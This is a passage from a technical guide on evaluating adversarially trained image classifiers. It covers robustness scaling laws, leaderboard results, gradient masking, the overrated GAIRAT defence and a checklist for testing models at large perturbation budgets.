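Below that extreme, the laws help divide a fixed amount of compute. With good generated images, the network and the number of images should grow at about the same rate. All versions of the law indicate that the WideResNet-70-16 of 2023 was too large for the data it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a WideResNet-82-8 on more data and reached 71.59%, almost a point higher than the larger network. Their network had 79 million parameters instead of 267 million.

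A team that wants to use less compute per prediction can choose an even smaller network. Halving the network from its best size and training it on more images should give the same loss with only about 10% more training compute.

### The best results in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models listed there with ordinary ones. The highest scores were:

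| Dataset | Budget | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 62.12% |

MeanSparse modifies a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. On CIFAR-10 it builds on the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, so it has the same 366 million parameters and 500 million training samples. Swin-L is a transformer, a different type of network, with about 200 million parameters. The ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million photographs.

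The newest CIFAR-10 entries in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024, which suggests that progress on this benchmark has slowed. However, the comparison would omit any results not submitted to the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the unmodified WideResNet-94-16 first, so the ranking depends on which entries are included.

These records took far more compute than most projects have. Someone training a ResNet-18 on 50,000 images shouldn't treat 75% as the target, but generated images are worth trying at that size too.

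### When adversarial training on few samples hurts

Too little data can limit the gain from adversarial training, or even leave the model less robust than clean training would. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) shows this loss of robustness for directed attacks, which concentrate on the part of the input that identifies the class.

In their linear model, the first input value is +r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and all remaining values are random noise. The attack changes only the first value. With fewer examples than input values, the noise also separates the training examples by chance, and the classifier uses both. Training to the widest margin against attacks of size ε gives the first value and the noise weights in the ratio

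$$(r-2\varepsilon):2\gamma$$

where γ is the margin that the noise alone provides. The attack brings the classes closer together in the one direction that matters, so the classifier relies more on chance differences.

With r = 12, 1,000 input values, 50 examples and noise with a standard deviation of 1, γ is about 4.4. After clean training, the ratio is 12 to 8.8, and an attack of 4.5 fools the classifier about 2% of the time. After adversarial training at 4.5, the ratio is 3 to 8.8, and the same attack succeeds about 30% of the time. Clean error also rises, from almost zero to 2%. Clarysse and colleagues prove that, in this model, robust error increases steadily with the training budget whenever there are fewer than d − 1 examples.

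The effect also appears in photographs. In Clarysse and colleagues' version of the Waterbirds dataset, a network classifies birds pasted onto random backgrounds as water birds or land birds. One attack changes the brightness of the bird but not the background, and another blurs the bird as if it were moving. Adversarial training raised the robust error against both attacks with 20 training images, but lowered the error against motion blur with 50. Early stopping didn't remove the effect on small samples.

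Adversarial training against ordinary L∞ and L2 attacks did help, even on small samples, so this counter-case is no reason to avoid adversarial training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. It matters for someone who has a few dozen images and wants to defend against stickers, shadows or blur. A clean-trained network may then be more robust than an adversarially trained one, so it is worth testing both.

### Telling a data limit from a capacity limit

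The training and test losses under the same full-strength attack show whether to try enlarging the network or the training data first. Both losses should be plain cross-entropy, and measuring the training loss without random augmentation helps because augmentation makes the training images harder to classify.

As the training set grows, the lowest training loss a given network can reach normally rises, and the test loss falls towards it. The current training loss is therefore an optimistic estimate of the test loss that more data of the same kind could achieve. In Xing and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs with an attack budget of 2/255, the training loss was 0.34 and the test loss 0.52, so more images could lower the test loss by at most about 0.18. Getting it below 0.34 would take a larger network or longer and better optimisation.

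The comparison is easy to misread at the best checkpoint. Early stopping can leave many attacked training images unfitted, which looks like a shortage of capacity, but the same network may fit nearly all of them if training continues. So it makes sense to let one run go to the end, purely as a diagnosis, and look at the final losses:

| Final training loss under attack | Final test loss under attack | Tighter limit | What to try first |
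|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Much higher | Data | Unlabelled or generated images, or stronger regularisation |
| High and no longer falling | Only slightly higher | Capacity or optimisation | A lower learning rate or gradual budget, then a larger network |
| High and no longer falling | Much higher | Both | More data and a larger network together |
| Still falling | Falling too | Neither yet | Longer training |

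The CIFAR-10 networks from Schmidt and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues belong in the first row because they did far better on attacked training images than on attacked test images. A network that predicts the same class for every image belongs in the second row, and enlarging it may not help if the learning rate is causing the problem.

These losses are less informative when training uses each generated image only once, because the network then cannot memorise the images and the remaining gap mostly measures how far they differ from real ones. A more direct test is to train twice more, once with half the images and once with half the parameters, and see in which run robust accuracy falls further. For a network with 267 million parameters and 50 million images, the law of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts that halving the data would raise the loss by 0.022 and halving the network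 would raise it by 0.011, so adding images would help more than enlarging the network.

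## Testing a model trained for a large budget

A robustness test at a large budget can go wrong in two ways. A weak attack misses the network's mistakes and makes it look safer than it is. A strong attack may change what the image shows, and the test then counts a sensible prediction as an error. The following order guards against both problems, with budgets for a CIFAR-10 network that has to withstand 16/255:

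1. Choose the checkpoint on held-out training images. Choosing it on the test images would inflate every later score.
2. Measure clean accuracy, which shows how much ordinary performance the network gave up.
3. Run a strong gradient-based attack such as GAMA at 4, 8, 12, 16, 24, 32 and 128/255. The curve shows where robustness runs out, and the largest budget shows whether the attack works at all.
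4. Run AutoAttack at 8/255 and 16/255. A score far below the PGD score means that the network mainly resists PGD.
5. Run Square and RayS at 16/255 to find mistakes on images that people would probably still recognise.
6. Group the images by contrast to see whether the errors come from attacks that changed the label.
7. Train again from other random seeds, which exposes a lucky or broken run.
8. Compare the result with another method at the same clean accuracy.

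### Several budgets and equal clean accuracy

These ResNet-18 results from Addepalli and colleagues show why one budget isn't enough. The attack is GAMA.

| Method | Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12% | 49.03% | 30.84% | 15.77% |
| PGD | 10/255 | 79.38% | 49.28% | 32.40% | 18.18% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.66% | 36.95% | 26.73% |
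| OA-AT | 16/255 | 80.24% | 51.40% | 36.01% | 22.73% |

Interpolating between the columns, the two networks trained at 16/255 change places at a test budget of about 11/255.

The ranking at 16/255 also depends on clean accuracy. PGD leads OA-AT by four points, but its clean accuracy is 15 points lower. We can estimate PGD's robust accuracy at OA-AT's clean accuracy of 80.24% by interpolating between the PGD networks trained at 8/255 and 10/255. The estimate is about 17.0% at a test budget of 16/255, nearly six points below OA-AT.

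Comparing methods at equal clean accuracy requires training each one at several budgets or several values of β. The right accuracy to match depends on the application. If a clean accuracy of 65% is acceptable, OA-AT needs retuning to 65% before anyone can say which method is better at that accuracy.

Measuring robust accuracy at several budgets also tests the attack. Every change that fits within 8/255 also fits within 12/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack is missing adversarial examples at the larger budget.

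### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that successful attacks on a network exist, but its gradients don't lead to them. For example, multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 changes none of its predictions, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of the right class now rounds to 1 for most images, so the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and PGD can't use it to find an attack.

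It can also arise by accident. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained CIFAR-100 networks with identical settings and different random seeds. Two of them compare as follows:

| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

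Anyone looking only at clean accuracy and PGD would pick the unstable run, which is half as robust. Its Square score reveals the problem. PGD uses gradients and Square doesn't, so PGD should do at least about as well as Square at fooling the model. A Square score well below the PGD score is therefore strong evidence of gradient masking. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable when its Square score was at least 8 points below its PGD score.

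The problem has been traced to the TRADES attack, which is designed to push the clean and attacked predictions apart while training pulls them together. The network can become resistant to that particular attack. In some epochs, it classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones.

A second sign of masking is that more attack steps don't lower accuracy, but this sign is ambiguous. On the OA-AT network, PGD left 56.15% accuracy at 8/255 after 1,000 steps, and 55.37% with 50 steps and 1,000 random restarts. AutoAttack lowered it to 50.88%, and Addepalli and colleagues found no masking in their other checks. PGD with a fixed step size levels off early, as Croce and Hein also observed, while their version, which adjusts the step size, keeps improving. A plateau therefore shows that PGD has reached its limit, and the next thing to try is a different loss or attack. A single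 100-step run of GAMA lowered accuracy to 51.40%, so it is a good choice for frequent testing.

The clearest sign that an attack is failing is accuracy above chance at a budget where no classifier can beat chance. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every image grey, so if a CIFAR-10 network still scores 30%, the attack has missed adversarial examples that exist. Accuracy under a working attack usually falls to zero, as it did for OA-AT under PGD-7, although a constant classifier stays at 10% at any budget. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports a defence, Adversarial Interpolation, whose accuracy stayed above zero even when PGD could change images by any amount.

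Two checks that need less compute work during training. The loss under FGSM should rise roughly in a straight line as the budget grows. FOSC, which measures how much an attack could still improve, should stay low. In the unstable TRADES runs, FOSC jumped within an epoch while PGD-10 accuracy hardly changed.

### How GAIRAT's lead disappeared

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) is a good example of a defence that ordinary PGD tests overrated. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, start from the observation that even large networks struggle to fit all their attacked training images. They therefore concentrate training on images close to the decision boundary. They count the PGD steps κ, out of at most K, that an image withstands, and weight its loss by

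$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

before rescaling the weights within the batch. With K = 10 and λ = 0, an image that withstands three steps has a weight of 0.98, and one that withstands seven has a weight of 0.02.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained a network with this method (GAIRAT) on CIFAR-10 alone and multiplied its output scores by 10 while computing the attack. This scaling reduced accuracy under PGD-20 at a budget of 0.031 from 53.76% to 43.89%, whereas PGD with 200 small steps had hardly lowered it. A standard network's accuracy was 46.73% without the scaling and 52.61% with it, so GAIRAT was less robust when each network faced the stronger attack against it.

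Scaling the scores can help because it changes how strongly the attack pushes the image towards each wrong class. The cross-entropy gradient pushes towards every wrong class in proportion to its probability. Suppose the scores are 1.0 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0.5 for each of eight other classes. Dog has only 14% of the probability on wrong classes, so most of the push goes towards classes that are harder to reach. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises dog's share to 72%. AutoAttack doesn't need the scores to be scaled, since one of its versions of PGD uses a loss that doesn't depend on their scale.

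*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger drop on a ResNet-18. Its own method, LRAT, shifts weight between the clean and attacked versions of each image and never discards any images.

| Method | Clean | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack | PGD minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.88% | 51.16% | 49.74% | 48.57% | 2.6 points |
| GAIRAT | 80.97% | 56.29% | 45.77% | 32.57% | 23.7 points |
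| LRAT | 82.80% | 53.01% | 50.49% | 48.60% | 4.4 points |

GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the training images a weight below 0.2. Gao and colleagues also found that the 10,000 images most vulnerable to PGD are not the same as the 10,000 most vulnerable to C&W. Weights based on PGD are therefore too low for many images that are vulnerable to another attack. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) gives a similar explanation for the weak AutoAttack results of GAIRAT and a related method, MAIL. LRAT avoids the collapse, but under AutoAttack it is no better than standard training.

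*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) acknowledges in a revised version that its method defends very well against PGD but not equally well against all attacks.

### How large a difference to expect

For reweighted losses, the difference between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy depends on how severe the weighting is. For GAIRAT, it was 24 points on the ResNet-18 and 18 on a WideResNet-32-10, though the second figure is less certain because the published AutoAttack and C&W entries are identical. For MART, which weights only its KL penalty, the difference was about 4 points in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) and 7 in the comparison by Zhou and Pei.

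Losses without reweighting can show a difference as large as MART's. Accuracy fell 7 points for standard training on the WideResNet. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a 9-point drop for a single-step method, from 51.31% under PGD-50 to 42.43% under AutoAttack. A difference of 3 to 9 points is therefore ordinary at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and one above 10 needs an explanation.

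A small difference doesn't make a method better than its baseline, though, so the comparison should use the AutoAttack scores themselves. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) found that GAIRAT, MART and MMA all improved on standard training under PGD but did worse under the strongest attack in AutoAttack.

### Why a large budget needs two tests

Some attacks at 16/255 change what a person sees in the image, so Addepalli and colleagues use two kinds of attack. They measure the worst case with white-box attacks, which have access to the network's weights and gradients. They use Square and RayS to measure robustness to attacks that mostly don't change the label a person would give the image.

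A toy model illustrates the problem. One input value matches the true class 90% of the time and represents what a person sees, while many other values are each weakly correlated with the class. An ordinary classifier can rely on the weak values, so an attack on it changes only those, and a person would notice nothing. A robust classifier relies on the strong value, so an attack that follows its gradients has to change what the person sees.

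Square tries random changes and keeps those that help, while RayS uses a binary search. Neither follows the gradients, and the resulting images look much more like the originals than those from gradient-based attacks do. This comparison rests on visual inspection, not a study with human labellers. The toy model doesn't settle the question either, because any successful attack on its robust classifier has to change the strong value.

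RayS is the weaker of the two attacks, but it still finds mistakes that Square misses, so an image should count as robust only if it survives both. Adding RayS lowered accuracy at 16/255 from 28.5% to 27.2% on the AWP network and lowered it from 31.2% to 29.6% on the OA-AT network.

AWP's white-box score was 19.7%, a difference of 7.5 points. Some of this difference comes from attacks that changed the label, and some from Square and RayS being weaker attacks. OA-AT's training uses a PGD attack with an LPIPS penalty, which can help separate these two causes. OA-AT stayed ahead of AWP as the weight of the penalty increased, so its lead doesn't depend on one definition of "recognisable".

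### Grouping images by contrast

Because low-contrast images are easier to turn into another class, Addepalli and colleagues give each image a contrast score:

1. For each pixel, compute the absolute deviation in each of the three colour channels and average the three.
2. Keep the 20% of pixels with the largest averages.
3. Compute the variance in brightness among those pixels for each channel, and average the three variances.

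They then sort the test images by this contrast score into ten equal groups. White-box accuracy in the highest-contrast groups is the most useful figure at 16/255, because those images usually stay recognisable under the strongest attack available. If a new method improves accuracy mainly in the low-contrast groups, the model may only have learned to keep predicting the original labels for attacked images that no longer fit them.

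Each group has 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At an accuracy of 23%, the standard error is 1.3 points, so a steady trend across the groups is more convincing than a difference in any one of them. Contrast only approximates human judgement, so it makes sense to have people label a few dozen attacked images from both ends of the contrast range.

### Checkpoints, seeds and a new ε*

For checkpoint selection, Addepalli and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, balanced across the classes, and 2,500 each for CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They chose the baselines' checkpoints by accuracy under a 7-step PGD attack. This method is quick, but on an unstable TRADES run it can select the checkpoint with the worst gradient masking. Running the Square attack on the held-out images for the best few checkpoints prevents this.

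When training is stable, random seeds matter little. Over three OA-AT runs, the standard deviation was below 0.2 points for clean accuracy and for accuracy under every attack. But for TRADES on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, 7 of 10 runs were unstable. With β = 6 none were, and with β = 1 all ten were. An average over seeds would hide such failures, so the results should include the worst run. Even then, if one run in ten fails, there is a 73% chance that three seeds will miss the problem.

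A change of network, loss or training set also calls for a new estimate of ε*, for which the fine-tuning shortcut is accurate enough.

### The evaluation standard in 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard test, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) links its popularity to a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues. The checklist includes using varied attacks, checking that they have converged, and designing adaptive attacks for the particular defence. AutoAttack covers the first two, but testing a defence with an unusual component, such as a detector or random noise, still requires an adaptive attack.

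Implementation matters as much as the choice of attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result from all of them combined. AutoAttack's version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. It is worth reproducing a public network's published score with the same code before testing a new network.

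In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) criticize AutoAttack, as benchmarks use it, because it tests only one budget, doesn't indicate how far its result is from the worst case, and doesn't let the user adjust how much computation it uses. They propose combining minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change to each image that fools the network. One run then gives the accuracy at every budget, because the accuracy at a given budget is the share of images whose smallest change exceeds it.

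Rerunning AutoAttack at many budgets changed the rank of 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places under L2, and of all ten ImageNet defences by at least two under L∞. Only one pair was observed to switch order above the usual budget under L∞, so most of these rank changes probably happen below it. The PGD and OA-AT networks in the first table are another pair that switches order above the usual budget, also under L∞.

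For L∞ attacks at a fixed budget, AutoAttack is still hard to beat. With 12,000 queries per image, the new combination matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 networks that Scionis and colleagues had kept for testing, and left accuracy 0.2 points higher on average than AutoAttack did. The combination also contains no gradient-free attacks, so it could overestimate the robustness of a network with masked gradients. Someone with a target of 16/255 can answer the main criticism by running AutoAttack at several budgets.

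### A results table to fill in

The comparison network should have about the same clean accuracy as the new one. Each accuracy is the average over the seeds, and the last row shows the spread.

| Measurement | Comparison network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of training images | | |
| Method and training budget | | |
| Estimated ε* | | |
| Clean accuracy | | |
| GAMA at 4/255 | | |
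| AutoAttack at 8/255 | | |
| GAMA at 12/255 | | |
| AutoAttack at 16/255 | | |
| GAMA at 24/255 and 32/255 | | |
| PGD-50 at 128/255 (10% or less) | | |
| PGD-50 minus AutoAttack at 8/255 | | |
| Square alone at 8/255 | | |
| Square and RayS together at 16/255 | | |
| GAMA at 16/255, lowest-contrast tenth | | |
| GAMA at 16/255, highest-contrast tenth | | |
| Attacked images that people relabel at 16/255 | | |
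| Worst and best seed, AutoAttack at 16/255 | | |
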